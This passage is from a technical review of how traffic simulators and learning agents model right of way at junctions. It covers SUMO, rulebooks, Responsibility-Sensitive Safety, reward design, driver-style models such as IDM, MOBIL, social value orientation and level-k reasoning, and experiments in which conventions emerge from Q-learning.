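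A program must still choose which car goes first, and one option is to compare waiting times. SUMO's code contains a rule of this kind, suited to an all-way stop: the vehicle that has waited longer goes first, and if both have waited equally long, the one with the earlier arrival time goes. Two vehicles can still tie on both measures. Foretellix's *Junction Behavior*, the guide to a simulator for testing automated vehicles, treats two arrivals as simultaneous if they differ by less than a set amount. Vehicles at a four-way stop then yield to anyone on their right and, after that, to traffic going straight if they want to turn across it. Yielding to the right settles a tie between two neighbouring cars, but when four cars arrive together, each has another on its right and must yield to it, so none can go.

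If the vehicle at the front of a queue has hardly moved for 300 seconds, SUMO treats this as gridlock. As a last resort, it "teleports" the vehicle, taking it off the road and putting it back further along its route. SUMO logs a warning with the reason, such as "yield" for a vehicle that never found a gap in priority traffic. A researcher who counts only completed trips could miss that some of the vehicles were teleported.

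### Formulas, rankings and safe distances

The procedure so far tells a driver what to do next. Engineers also write priority rules as tests that they can apply to a whole trajectory, meaning the record of where each vehicle was at each moment. Temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, suits this purpose. A first attempt at the T-junction rule might be:

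always (main-road car is due within 5 seconds → side-road car is not in the conflict area until the main-road car has left it)

A computer can check any trajectory against this formula, but the formula is wrong. Suppose a side-road driver who needs 3 seconds to clear the conflict area enters it when the main-road car is 6 seconds away. One second later, the main-road car is due within 5 seconds and the side-road car is still in the area, so the driver violates the formula despite having done nothing wrong. The rule has to forbid *entering* the area, not being in it. It also needs an exception for when a main-road driver stops to let the side-road driver out, since otherwise the side-road driver may never accept the offer. Once someone has found all such exceptions, the rule is precise and easy to inspect, although "due within 5 seconds" is still an approximation of what Californian law calls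 an immediate hazard.

A formula that a trajectory either satisfies or violates cannot rank the options when every available action breaks some rule. In 2019 Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks for this problem. A rulebook scores how badly a trajectory violates each rule and ranks the rules by precedence. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. If a rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above yielding, and yielding above saving time, then waiting 8 seconds is better than pulling out and making the main-road car brake slightly, and so is waiting 8 minutes. With a weighted sum, a long enough delay would outweigh the braking. The ranking may leave some pairs of rules unordered, so engineers do not have to settle every priority in advance.

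Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017, covers what the driver with priority must do. One of its principles is that right of way is given, not taken. If a car wrongly pulls out of a side road, the car on the main road must brake as long as it can still avoid a crash. A main-road car that is travelling at 15 metres per second, takes 1 second to respond and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 15 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 37.5 metres to stop. If it is 75 metres away when the other car pulls out, it can stop in time, so it must brake even though it has priority. At 30 metres it cannot stop in time, and if braking is its only way to avoid the crash, the side-road car is responsible.

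This principle is close to the German and Californian advice on giving up priority, but other drivers can exploit it. A driver known to follow it will always brake for somebody who pushes in early enough. Soni and Fox found the same weakness in vehicles programmed to stop for any obstacle.

### Priority as a penalty

In reinforcement learning, a researcher can write a priority rule into the reward, for instance by subtracting a fixed amount whenever an agent fails to yield. Li and colleagues did something similar in their grid world, where a forbidden move is easy to detect because it depends only on which cell the agent enters. Failing to yield is harder to detect because it depends on what the other driver would otherwise have done.

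Suppose the side-road car pulls out in front of the car that is 75 metres away, but takes 5.5 seconds to clear the conflict area instead of 3. The main-road car would have arrived after 5 seconds, so it has to brake at about 0.5 m/s², which a driver can do by easing off the accelerator. If it had been only 45 metres away, it would have had to brake at about 2.5 m/s², which its passengers would notice. Both are near misses of a sort, but only the second looks like a failure to yield, so the designer has to set a braking threshold between these two values.

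Any threshold for penalising a failure to yield can lead to odd behaviour. If the penalty depends on how hard the main-road car brakes, the side-road driver may be penalised for braking that had another cause, such as a pedestrian further on. If it depends on the time between one car leaving the conflict area and the other arriving, a main-road driver who sees the danger early and slows down increases that time, so the offence goes undetected. A side-road driver can also avoid every penalty by never entering the junction, so the reward needs a penalty for delay as well.

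Whether agents follow the rule depends on the size of the penalty. If an agent loses 1 point for each second of waiting and 5 points for failing to yield, it scores higher by pushing in than by waiting 8 seconds. An agent that pushes in when the queue is long has therefore learned its reward correctly. The penalty must also arrive soon enough for training to connect it with the decision to pull out, which the agent makes several seconds before the other car brakes.

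### Drivers who break the rules

Some researchers think that a junction full of law-abiding drivers is unrealistic, so they write rule-breaking into the simulation by hand. Doniec, Espié and colleagues (2006) did this in *Traffic Simulation at Junction*, using ARCHISIM, a French simulator that also supplies the surrounding traffic for a driving simulator. They argued that ARCHISIM's usual competitors let vehicles into a junction only when their paths do not conflict, which removes the interactions that a person in a driving simulator should meet.

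Each ARCHISIM driver considers at most four other vehicles, because a real driver cannot manage many more at once. For each vehicle, the driver uses a payoff table to choose between going and stopping. Stopping always has a payoff of 0, and going while the other stops has a positive payoff. If both go and their paths conflict, both receive a negative payoff. The driver's view of who has priority determines which table applies.

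A simulated driver's view of who has priority can differ from the highway code. Eleven rules combine legal priority with impatience, distance to the conflict point and whether a vehicle has just moved off after stopping. An impatient driver without legal priority claims it if their car is nearer to the conflict point. A patient driver with legal priority may give it up to a car that is nearer. A vehicle that is physically in the way has priority regardless of the code. At higher speeds, the model uses time to the conflict point instead of distance.

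Drivers sometimes have to break traffic rules to get through a junction. When two vehicles coming from opposite directions both want to turn left, the French rule requires them to drive round each other before turning. Two lorries that try this block each other, so Doniec and colleagues wanted simulated drivers that could turn in front of one another instead.

Letting drivers push in produced new deadlocks, because they filled the middle of the junction and could not get out. To prevent this, each driver lists who is blocking whom, or soon will be, and works out when each vehicle could move before it acts. If an action would leave a vehicle with no future chance to move, the driver drops that action.

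Doniec and colleagues tested the model at a crossroads without signals, where drivers give way to the right. They ran the same traffic on the same roads with and without anticipation, at demands of up to 800 vehicles an hour. Deadlocks increased quickly with traffic when drivers did not anticipate, and nearly all of them disappeared when drivers did. Because only anticipation changed, the comparison shows that rule-breaking drivers need some foresight to keep a junction moving, but it does not show that the eleven rules match what French drivers do. Doniec and colleagues measured the number of deadlocks and left the effect on traffic statistics as the next step.

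In *Dealing with the right of way in advanced traffic simulation*, Reffet, Mathieu and colleagues (2017) worked with the carmaker Renault to simulate traffic in which dangerous situations arise from drivers' mistakes, so that engineers need not script each one. Their cautious drivers follow the traffic code strictly, drive slowly and keep a longer distance, while the aggressive ones disregard the code, drive fast and keep a shorter distance. Parameters set each driver's respect for the code, willingness to take risks, field of view and reaction time. The program also adds random errors to what some drivers see and anticipate.

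Reffet and colleagues' paper covers right of way less fully than its title suggests. It presents a design for simulating drivers who break rules, but they had implemented only overtaking on a two-lane road and were still developing a T-junction. They planned to validate the model by counting accidents and critical situations, but report expected results rather than measurements. The paper therefore gives no evidence about how rule-breaking drivers behave at a junction.

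### When norms conflict

*HAVA* (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment; Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines legal and social norms in a reinforcement-learning agent. Legal and safety norms are mandatory, so if the agent picks a forbidden action, the program replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The agent can break social norms, which a model learns from recorded behaviour, but doing so lowers its reputation, which scales its reward.

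Reputation *w* lies between 0 and 1. At each step the program measures how far the chosen action is from what each set of norms allows, and turns the worse of the two results into a score *δ*, which is 1 for full compliance. In the traffic experiment, *δ* fell to 0 if the speed was off by 1 km/h or more. The new reputation is

*w*′ = min(*w* + *α*(e^*w* − 1) + 0.001, *δ*)

so a violation lowers it at once and good behaviour restores it gradually. A smaller *α* means slower forgiveness. The agent receives *w*′ times any positive reward and 2 − *w*′ times any negative one. With no reputation, it earns nothing for progress and pays double for delay.

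In a small grid world where the social norm is to keep off a lawn, the most rewarding route depends on how quickly reputation recovers after a violation. When recovery took 4 steps, the route that broke the norm most earned 86 points, against 67 for the route around the lawn. When recovery took 5 steps, the route that broke the norm most earned 15. A route that cut across less of the lawn still earned the most until recovery took 9 steps.

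In the traffic experiment, Varys and colleagues put the agent on the western approach to a busy junction in SUMO. It had to leave to the east, and a vehicle going from north to south had priority over it. The agent's reward increased with its speed. The mandatory norms were the junction's priority rules and a 50 km/h speed limit, and the social norms were a range of acceptable speeds at each point. The table gives approximate finishing times in steps of a tenth of a second.

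| Driver | Time to finish | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 | Stop for the vehicle with priority |
| HAVA, slow forgiveness (45 steps) | 225 | Waits about as long as they do |
| HAVA, faster forgiveness (4 or 15 steps) | 200 | Passes too quickly |
| Mandatory norms only | 150 | Accelerates abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Social norms only | 160 | Accelerates normally, then crosses without stopping |

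The best evidence for the method is the agent with only mandatory norms, which broke no rule but still drove in a way that most people would dislike. However, the "human" drivers in the data were simulated with SUMO's own driver model, set to various top speeds and accelerations. A statistical test found no significant difference between their speeds and those of the slow-forgiveness agent (*p* = 0.42), which suggests that the agent successfully imitated SUMO's driver model but doesn't show that it drove like a person.

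The experiment also provides little evidence about learning to yield, because the simulator overrode any attempt to take the other vehicle's priority while the mandatory norms were in force. When Varys and colleagues removed those norms and switched off SUMO's safety checks, the agent drove straight through, even though it had learned from drivers who stopped. It did learn, through reputation, to accelerate like the other drivers. The learned norms record only how drivers usually behave, so they are closer to habits than to social norms.

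*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) models a conflict between two laws. A self-driving car is in the left lane when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on. The car should move right to let it pass, but a solid line forbids changing lanes, and other drivers honk at anyone who crosses it.

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses the actions it expects to lead to the observations it prefers. The agent scores each possible course of action by adding its risk and ambiguity, and favours the one with the lowest total. Risk is the gap between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how little the predicted observations would reveal about the true situation. In this model, the car's preferences depend on which legal context it believes it is in. It mildly prefers to reach the right lane in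 normal conditions and strongly prefers to do so in an emergency. It dislikes honking in both.

The car has to infer the legal context. It starts out 87.5% sure that conditions are normal, and a siren, which is 87.5% reliable, leads it to infer an emergency. Constant and colleagues ran seven conditions of ten decisions each, with the line full, dashed or changing from one to the other, and with the siren off, on or starting partway through. With a full line, the car kept to its lane when there was no siren and crossed despite the honking when there was one. With a dashed line, it crossed either way, but more confidently with the siren on. When a full line later became dashed, it waited for the change if there was no emergency and crossed before the change if there was one.

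The law requires this behaviour, and it follows directly from preferences that Constant and colleagues chose by hand to illustrate the idea. A simpler rulebook that ranked making way for an ambulance above respecting a full line would give the same result. The model adds uncertainty about which rule applies, and a measure of confidence that stays low until the siren makes this clear. It is also unusual in including disapproval, which drivers express by honking. But honking is a fixed consequence of crossing a full line, so the simulated drivers honk even at a car that is making way for an ambulance.

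Constant and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn its preferences from how often people do things, and so pick up local customs. For example, they expect pedestrians at a red light with no traffic to cross in France and to wait in Germany. Such frequencies would supply what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations. To learn normative expectations, the car would also need evidence of what people think others ought to do, such as whom they honk at and whom they excuse.

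## How different kinds of driver are represented

Two drivers can obey the same yield sign differently, one slowing early and the other braking at the last moment. The simplest way to represent this is to give each simulated driver its own parameter values in a formula. Other methods vary how much a driver cares about other people's payoffs, how far ahead it reasons about them, or what a learning program rewards it for.

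### Following another car

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) computes how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. In its usual form it has two equations:

acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

*s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

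Here *v* is the driver's speed, *s* is the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δ*v* is the speed at which the driver is approaching it. Five parameters describe the driver: desired speed *v*₀, time headway *T*, standstill gap *s*₀, maximum acceleration *a* and comfortable braking *b*. The driver speeds up towards *v*₀ on an empty road and brakes when *s* is too short compared with the desired gap *s*\*.

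When both vehicles travel at the same steady speed, the acceleration and Δ*v* are zero, and the gap settles at

*s* = (*s*₀ + *vT*) / √(1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴)

At 20 m/s, with *v*₀ = 30 m/s and *s*₀ = 2 m, a headway of 0.8 seconds gives a gap of about 20 metres, and a headway of 1.8 seconds gives about 42 metres. Both headways are plausible. According to *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, German driving schools recommend 1.8 seconds, while real drivers' headways range from 2 seconds down to 0.8 or less.

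*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) gives settings for three types of car driver and a lorry driver. The last two rows of the table show the formula's results for those settings. The stop line is modelled in the standard way, as an imaginary stationary vehicle of zero length placed on the line.

| | Normal | Timid | Aggressive | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (km/h) | 120 | 100 | 140 | 85 |
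| Time headway (s) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Standstill gap (m) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Steady gap at 20 m/s (m) | 34 | 47 | 22 | 63 |
| At 15 m/s, 75 m before a stop line | brakes at 0.8 m/s² | brakes at 2.7 m/s² | accelerates at 0.6 m/s² | brakes at 1.5 m/s² |

The aggressive driver is still speeding up at a point where the timid one is braking firmly. Both will stop at the line, but a driver on the main road could not tell from the approach that the aggressive driver will. German law requires drivers who must give way to show that they will wait, so the aggressive driver arguably breaks the rule even though they don't take anyone's priority.

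The IDM has no rules for right of way. Another part of the program has to decide whether the driver should stop at the line, and the IDM then determines how. The IDM also leaves out driver error. Treiber and colleagues designed it to be collision-free, and Kesting and colleagues point out that traffic models of this kind assume rational drivers who avoid crashes. An aggressive IDM driver is therefore pushy but makes no mistakes, so a researcher cannot use the model to estimate how many crashes aggression causes.

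Labels such as "normal" are not comparable across simulators. Farama Foundation's *Behavior*, the guide to vehicles in the highway-env simulator, lists a default headway of 1.5 seconds, a standstill gap of 10 metres, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and comfortable braking of 5 m/s². For the same desired speed, a driver with these defaults keeps the same gap at 20 m/s as Kesting and colleagues' timid driver, but accelerates and brakes harder than their aggressive one.

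### Changing lanes politely

MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", adds regard for other drivers. It uses a car-following model such as the IDM to predict how each affected driver's acceleration would change. A driver changes lanes if two conditions hold:

- the new follower would not have to brake harder than a safe limit, which Kesting and colleagues put at about 4 m/s²
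- own gain + *p* × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

All gains are in acceleration, and a loss counts as a negative gain. The politeness factor *p* ranges from 0 for selfish lane-hoppers to more than 1 for altruists who will accept a worse lane if the drivers behind gain enough (Georgantas, 2016, *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing*).

Suppose a lane change would increase a driver's acceleration by 0.8 m/s², reduce the new follower's by 1.5 and increase the old follower's by 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, the driver changes lanes if 0.8 − 1.2*p* > 0.2, that is, if *p* < 0.5. The safety condition does not depend on *p*, so even the most selfish driver will not force anyone to brake harder than the limit.

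Kesting and colleagues class the decision to enter a priority road as the same kind of problem as a lane change, so their rule can be applied to the T-junction. Suppose a normal driver waiting on the side road would gain 1.4 m/s² by pulling out, and a main-road car 45 metres away would then have to brake at 2.5 m/s². The side-road driver goes if 1.4 − 2.5*p* > 0.2, which means the politeness factor *p* must be below 0.48. A politer driver waits and appears to obey the yield sign. But the calculation does not include the sign, and moving it to the main road would not change the decision. Politeness can therefore produce the behaviour that a priority rule requires, even though the driver is not following such a rule.

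### Styles drawn from a population

A simulation with hundreds of drivers needs variety, but choosing each driver's parameters at random can produce unrealistic combinations. Lacroix, Mathieu and Kemeny (2009), in *The Use of Norms Violations to Model Agents Behavioral Variety*, give the example of a driver with strong acceleration and a long following time. They developed a method for keeping each driver's parameters consistent with one another in SCANeR, the software behind Renault's driving simulators.

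The model has three levels. An "institution" lists all the parameters and the values each can take. A "norm" narrows these to the ranges typical of one style, and a "behaviour" is one driver's set of values. Under the norm for normal motorway driving, drivers have a top speed of 100 to 140 km/h and a following time of 0.8 to 5 seconds, and they always observe priority. Under the aggressive norm, drivers have a top speed of 140 to 160 km/h and a following time of 0.1 to 1.2 seconds, and they may or may not observe priority.

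A violation is a value outside the norm's range, and the program can measure how large the violation is. If the norm is a following time of exactly 2 seconds, a driver who keeps 2.5 seconds deviates by 25%. If the norm is a range of values around 2 seconds, a driver who keeps 1.5 seconds may conform. In Lacroix and Mathieu (2012), *Automated generation of various and consistent populations in multi-agent simulations*, each norm also has a violation rate, which sets the share of drivers who deviate, and a maximum gap, which limits how far they can deviate.

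"Norm" here means roughly what is usual for a group. A driver who ignores every yield sign conforms to the norm for aggressive drivers, while one who stays 6 seconds behind the car ahead violates the norm for normal drivers, even though this is legal. The model does not include disapproval or expectations about what people ought to do. *Formalizing the Construction of Populations in Multi-Agent Simulations* calls the same idea "behavioral patterns", a term less likely to mislead.

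Lacroix, Rouelle and colleagues (2009), in *Informal Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in SCANeR™*, simulated 3,000 vehicles an hour on 11 km of motorway and found that speeds varied more when they used norms than when every driver had the default settings. But they chose the ranges by hand and had not yet calibrated them on real traffic. The priority setting also has little effect on a motorway, so the test provides almost no evidence about junctions.

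### Caring about the other driver's payoff

Social value orientation (SVO) comes from psychology, where researchers use it to describe how people divide rewards between themselves and others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, apply it to driving. They express a driver's orientation as an angle *φ*:

utility = cos *φ* × own payoff + sin *φ* × other's payoff

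A driver with *φ* = 0° is egoistic and counts only their own payoff. A prosocial driver (45°) counts both drivers' payoffs equally, and an altruistic driver (90°) counts only the other's. A competitive driver (−45°) wants to do better than the other driver. MOBIL's politeness factor corresponds to tan *φ*, which is the weight on the other driver's payoff once the formula is divided by cos *φ*. A politeness of 0.5 corresponds to about 27°, and a politeness of 1 to 45°.

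In the junction game, the driver who goes first gets a payoff of 3 and the one who goes second gets 1. To a driver with angle *φ*, going first is therefore worth 3 cos *φ* + sin *φ*, and going second is worth cos *φ* + 3 sin *φ*. The driver prefers to go first when *φ* is below 45°, prefers to go second when it is above 45°, and is indifferent at 45°.

Considerate drivers do not solve the problem, because two altruists each want the other to go first and can both end up waiting. Each would rather go than have nobody move, so there are still two equilibria in which one goes and the other waits, and the drivers still have no way to know which to choose. If they choose at random, an altruist finds going and waiting equally good when the other goes with probability *p* and 1 − 11*p* = 3*p*, which gives *p* = 1/14. The table shows the result for pairs of identical drivers, using actual payoffs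 before any weighting.

| Both drivers | Each goes | Both go | Both wait | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic (0°) | 21% | 4.6% | 62% | 0.21 |
| Prosocial (45°) | 14% | 2.0% | 73% | 0.29 |
| Altruistic (90°) | 7% | 0.5% | 86% | 0.21 |
| Any of these, with a priority rule | – | 0% | 0% | 2 |

Altruists crash much less often than egoists but waste so much time that they do no better on average. Prosocial drivers want exactly what is best for the pair, but two drivers who go with the same probability and have no cue to tell them apart can get at most 0.29. A priority rule is worth about seven times as much, and considerate drivers need one almost as much as selfish drivers do.

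Regard for others helps more when one driver visibly has more at stake. Suppose again that the main-road driver gains 5 from going first and everything else stays the same. The side-road driver then prefers to go second at any angle above about 27°, and the main-road driver prefers to go first at any angle below about 63°. Two drivers between these angles agree on the order without a rule, if each knows what the other stands to gain. An observer might think they were following a convention that favours the main road.

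The formula gives strange results for competitive drivers. At −45°, a crash that harms both drivers equally has a utility of zero, however severe, because neither loses more than the other. Yielding has a negative utility, so a purely competitive driver would rather crash than yield. Schwarting and colleagues treat safety as a separate constraint, so the angle affects only the choice among manoeuvres that the constraint allows.

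A single angle also leaves out entitlement and history. It gives the same weight to a driver who has waited their turn as to one who has just pushed in, though people often treat the two differently. To model drivers who resent queue-jumpers, a researcher has to extend the formula, for example with a weight that depends on what the other driver did.

### Thinking about what the other driver thinks

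Level-k models vary how many steps of reasoning a driver takes. Experimental economists developed them in the 1990s to explain how people play unfamiliar games. A level-0 driver follows a simple habit without considering anyone else. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 driver assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

In the junction game, suppose level-0 drivers always go. Level-1 drivers expect this and wait. Level-2 drivers expect the other to wait, so they go, and level-3 drivers wait again. The results depend on who meets whom:

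- a level-1 and a level-2 driver get through smoothly, because each is right about the other
- two level-1 drivers both wait
- two level-2 drivers crash

All these drivers have the same payoffs and differ only in what they believe about other people. Because of these beliefs, the level-1 driver looks cautious and the level-2 driver looks aggressive. The behaviour keeps alternating from one level to the next, so more reasoning does not consistently make a driver bolder.

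The outcome depends heavily on the habit the researcher gives to level-0 drivers, who follow it without thinking. If they respect the main road's priority, the best reply at level 1 is to respect it too, and the same holds at every higher level, so the whole population follows the rule. A level-k model can explain why drivers misjudge each other at a junction with no clear rule, but not where a rule came from if level-0 drivers already follow it.

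In the simplest version, a driver's belief about other drivers' levels never changes. A level-2 driver who has met ten other level-2 drivers still expects the eleventh to wait. Letting drivers revise their estimate of the other driver's level fixes this but makes the program more complicated.

### One policy with many reward weights

For drivers who learn by reinforcement, a researcher could train a separate policy for each type. Reward conditioning avoids this by training one policy that can drive in many styles. A simple reward might be

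*R* = −*w*₁ × (seconds of delay) − *w*₂ × (crash) − *w*₃ × (failure to yield)

where the last two quantities are 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a set of weights for each agent. It adds the weights to what the agent observes and uses them to compute that agent's reward. The policy therefore learns how to act for a given situation and a given set of weights. After training, the researcher sets the weights to obtain a particular style. The developers of Gigaflow, a simulator in which driving policies learn by self-play, used this technique to get a varied population from a single policy.

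With *w*₁ = 1 and a negligible crash risk, raising *w*₃ from 5 to 20 makes a side-road driver wait up to 20 seconds before pushing in, instead of 5. A weight on the other driver's delay would make the agent considerate, and its angle could be used as an input in the same way.

Each agent sees its own weights but not those of other agents. If a main-road agent could read the side-road agent's weights, it would know at once whether that agent was about to push in. Real drivers have no such information. The main-road agent therefore has to judge from the other car's movements and from how common each driving style was in training, much like the main-road driver in the earlier game, who met an unknown share of aggressive drivers. Varied weights also make the copies in self-play less alike. However, the copies still share one policy, and a person may drive in a way that no set of weights produces.

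The reward contains no term for guilt or fear of honking, so no setting of these three weights will make an agent yield for either reason. Different weights also do not always produce visibly different behaviour. At a junction so quiet that no driver ever has to yield, drivers with very different values of *w*₃ will behave identically.

### Lasting types, passing moods and differences in skill

A driver type is meant to stay the same, so a simulation needs another way to represent changes within one driver. For example, a person who is timid on an empty road may push in after waiting five minutes at a junction. In SUMO, a driver's impatience grows with waiting time. Lacroix, Rouelle and colleagues describe a similar aggressiveness level in SCANeR. It rises when a driver has been unable to reach their desired speed for a while, or has been waiting at a junction, and falls slowly once they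 are driving at 80% of that speed or more. At high levels, the driver starts to break sign and priority rules.

Kesting and colleagues model the effect of a traffic jam, and the result goes the other way. Most drivers leave longer time gaps after being stuck in congestion, so the model raises the headway from its normal value *T*₀ towards 1.8*T*₀. It tracks how well the driver has been getting on with a number *λ*, which moves towards the ratio of current to desired speed over about five minutes, and sets

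*T* = *T*₀(1.8 − 0.8*λ*)

A normal driver who has been driving at their desired speed starts with *λ* = 1 and a headway of 1.5 seconds. After five minutes at a standstill, *λ* falls to 0.37 and the headway rises to about 2.3 seconds, which is longer than the timid driver's headway on a free road. Frustration may well make drivers bolder at junctions and more sluggish in jams, but a model with only one of these effects should not be used to simulate the other situation.

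A driver's behavior can also change suddenly. In *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (Zhang, Wu and Sun, 2025), one driver can switch between several sets of IDM parameters. The set in use depends on two hidden states, the driver's current mode (such as accelerating aggressively or following steadily) and the traffic condition (such as free flow or stop-and-go). The program uses data to estimate the probability of each change of state. A usually relaxed driver can therefore act aggressively in congestion without becoming a different type.

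Drivers also differ in ability, which can be mistaken for preference. A lorry driver may seem cautious only because the lorry is slow, and a person with slow reactions may keep a long headway to compensate. Incentives can help to distinguish ability from preference. Someone who waits because they dislike risk should accept a shorter gap when they are late for a flight, but a lorry driver who is late still needs a long gap because the lorry takes just as long to clear the junction.

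Most of the methods above represent differences in drivers' preferences. SVO angles and reward weights change what a driver wants, but not the driver's eyesight or vehicle. The level in a level-k model is closer to ability, or at least to belief. To represent bad drivers, a researcher has to add errors and delays separately, as Reffet and colleagues planned to do at Renault.

### Estimating types from recorded driving

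To fit the IDM to a real driver, researchers start with a recording of one car following another. They simulate the following car behind the recorded leader and adjust the model's parameters until the simulated gaps or speeds are as close as possible to the real ones. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) reports errors of 11% to 30%, and attributes much of this error to differences between drivers and to changes in each driver's style over time.

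*Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) compares fitting a car-following model to one driver with fitting it to several at once, using recordings of American traffic. Errors were 8.3% to 12.5% for one driver following another, and 12.8% to 32.4% when one set of parameters was used for several drivers. The increase is good evidence that drivers differ, but even the single-driver errors are large enough that a fixed set of parameters describes any driver only roughly.

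*Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) recommends at least 300 seconds of complete data, during which the driver's behaviour does not change significantly. This is awkward because Kesting and colleagues' driver also takes about five minutes to adapt to a jam. A meeting at a junction lasts only a few seconds and provides much less information about the driver. If a side-road driver refuses a 4-second gap and accepts a 7-second one, we can infer only that their critical gap is between the two, assuming it stayed the same while they waited.

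Different parameters can also produce the same behaviour. The highway-env default driver and Kesting and colleagues' timid driver keep identical gaps at 20 m/s if they have the same desired speed, because 10 + 20 × 1.5 and 4 + 20 × 1.8 both equal 40. An observer would need a recording at another speed to tell them apart. Reward weights are similarly ambiguous, since doubling all of them leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Zhang and colleagues add that most recorded driving is ambiguous, and that fitting one set of parameters to all of it tends to produce an average driver unlike any real one.

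Lacroix and Mathieu tried to recover whole driving styles automatically. They simulated a motorway on which 80% of drivers were normal, 10% cautious and 10% aggressive, recorded the speed and following time of 3,471 vehicles, and had a program sort them into groups. It returned nine norms instead of three, because the method fixes the number of groups at (*d* + 1)², where *d* is the number of quantities measured. But a new population generated from the nine norms still differed from the original by less than 3% on average. A simulation can therefore closely reproduce a population's statistics using driver types that don't match the original ones.

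To estimate a driver's SVO angle, Schwarting and colleagues predict the path the driver would take at each of many angles, and give the most weight to the angles whose predictions come closest to the actual path. This works only while two drivers affect each other. An egoist and an altruist, for example, will both pull out of a side road if the nearest car is 200 metres away, so that choice doesn't distinguish them. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was poor at first, converged quickly once the two cars had to interact, and drifted away again afterwards.

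Even a good estimate may not describe a lasting type. In one recorded merge on an American motorway, Schwarting and colleagues estimated that the driver already in the lane was egoistic after 2 seconds, more prosocial after 5, when the driver dropped back to make room, and egoistic again once the other car was in. The driver may have briefly become more considerate, or may have been equally selfish throughout and dropped back on seeing that the other car was coming in regardless.

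The same problem arises when a side-road driver waits at the T-junction. The table lists five explanations for the wait, each with a change that should make the driver go if that explanation is correct.

| Why the driver waits | Change that should make them go |
|---|---|
| Strong dislike of risk | Make a collision harmless |
| Slow car | Give them a faster one |
| Regard for the main-road driver | Let the main-road driver lose nothing by slowing down |
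| Belief that the main-road driver will not stop | Show them that main-road drivers usually stop |
| Reluctance to break the priority rule | Move the yield sign to the main road |

A researcher can make all five changes in a simulation, but recordings of real traffic rarely include any of them. A researcher who estimates a driver's type from recordings has therefore usually assumed an explanation for the driver's behavior and is measuring only its strength.

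## Experiments in which simple learning agents settle who yields

Traffic recordings seldom show why a driver waited. In a learning experiment, the researcher decides what the simulated drivers know at the start. If a driver begins with no priority rule and ends up waiting for cars on its right, it must have learned the habit from its payoffs and the drivers it met. The simulated drivers are very simple, often just a few stored numbers each, so tracing how such a habit forms is fairly easy.

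### Learning from strangers

Sen and Airiau (2007) asked in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* whether a population would settle on one rule if each agent learned only from its own encounters, a process they called social learning. Each agent meets many different partners, so it cannot adapt to just one of them.

Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, describe two road problems: which side to drive on, and who yields when two cars reach a junction from neighbouring roads. At the junction, a driver learns one policy for when the other car is on its left and another for when it is on its right. The driver can observe the other driver's action, but not their identity or payoff.

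With the junction game's payoffs, a rule could start by accident. Suppose each driver uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates what each action is worth, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. A new driver, whose estimates are all zero, meets a car on its right. It goes, the other car waits, and the payoff of 3 raises its estimate for going to 0.3. The next time, both cars go and crash, for a payoff of −10. The estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.73, so the driver now prefers to wait for cars on its right. Going then becomes slightly safer for anyone who has this driver on their left. As drivers go more often when the other car is on their left, more of the drivers they meet crash into them and learn to wait for cars on the right too. If the early crashes had mostly taught drivers to wait for cars on their left, the opposite rule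 could have spread.

Mukherjee and colleagues published numbers only for the simpler problem, which side of the road to drive on. They placed 225 drivers on a 15-by-15 grid. Two drivers got 4 each if they chose the same side and −1 each if they chose different sides. The researchers counted a norm as established once the average payoff reached 3.5. Drivers who choose at random average 1.5. Drivers who all agree on a side but still pick at random a tenth of the time, as the Q-learners did, average just over 3.5, so the threshold requires nearly complete agreement.

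The speed depended heavily on how the drivers learned.

| Learners | How they choose | Rounds until a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Usually take the action with the best estimated payoff | about 100 |
| WoLF-PHC | Adjust the probability of each action, faster when doing badly | about 1,000 |
| Fictitious play | Count what others have done and choose the best reply | about 50,000 |
| Q-learning mixed with either of the others | – | within about 500 |
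| WoLF-PHC mixed with fictitious play | – | about 2,000 |

Fictitious play was very slow when all the agents used it, but not when it was mixed with other learning rules. Agents using it respond to what they have seen others do, so they probably settle quickly once some of the others start to favour one side.

The agents settled on keep-left and keep-right about equally often, as one would expect when both give the same reward. Mukherjee and colleagues quote Young's observation that societies often reach a convention informally and only later write it into law, so starting without a traffic code is less artificial than it may seem.

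### Neighbours and stubborn drivers

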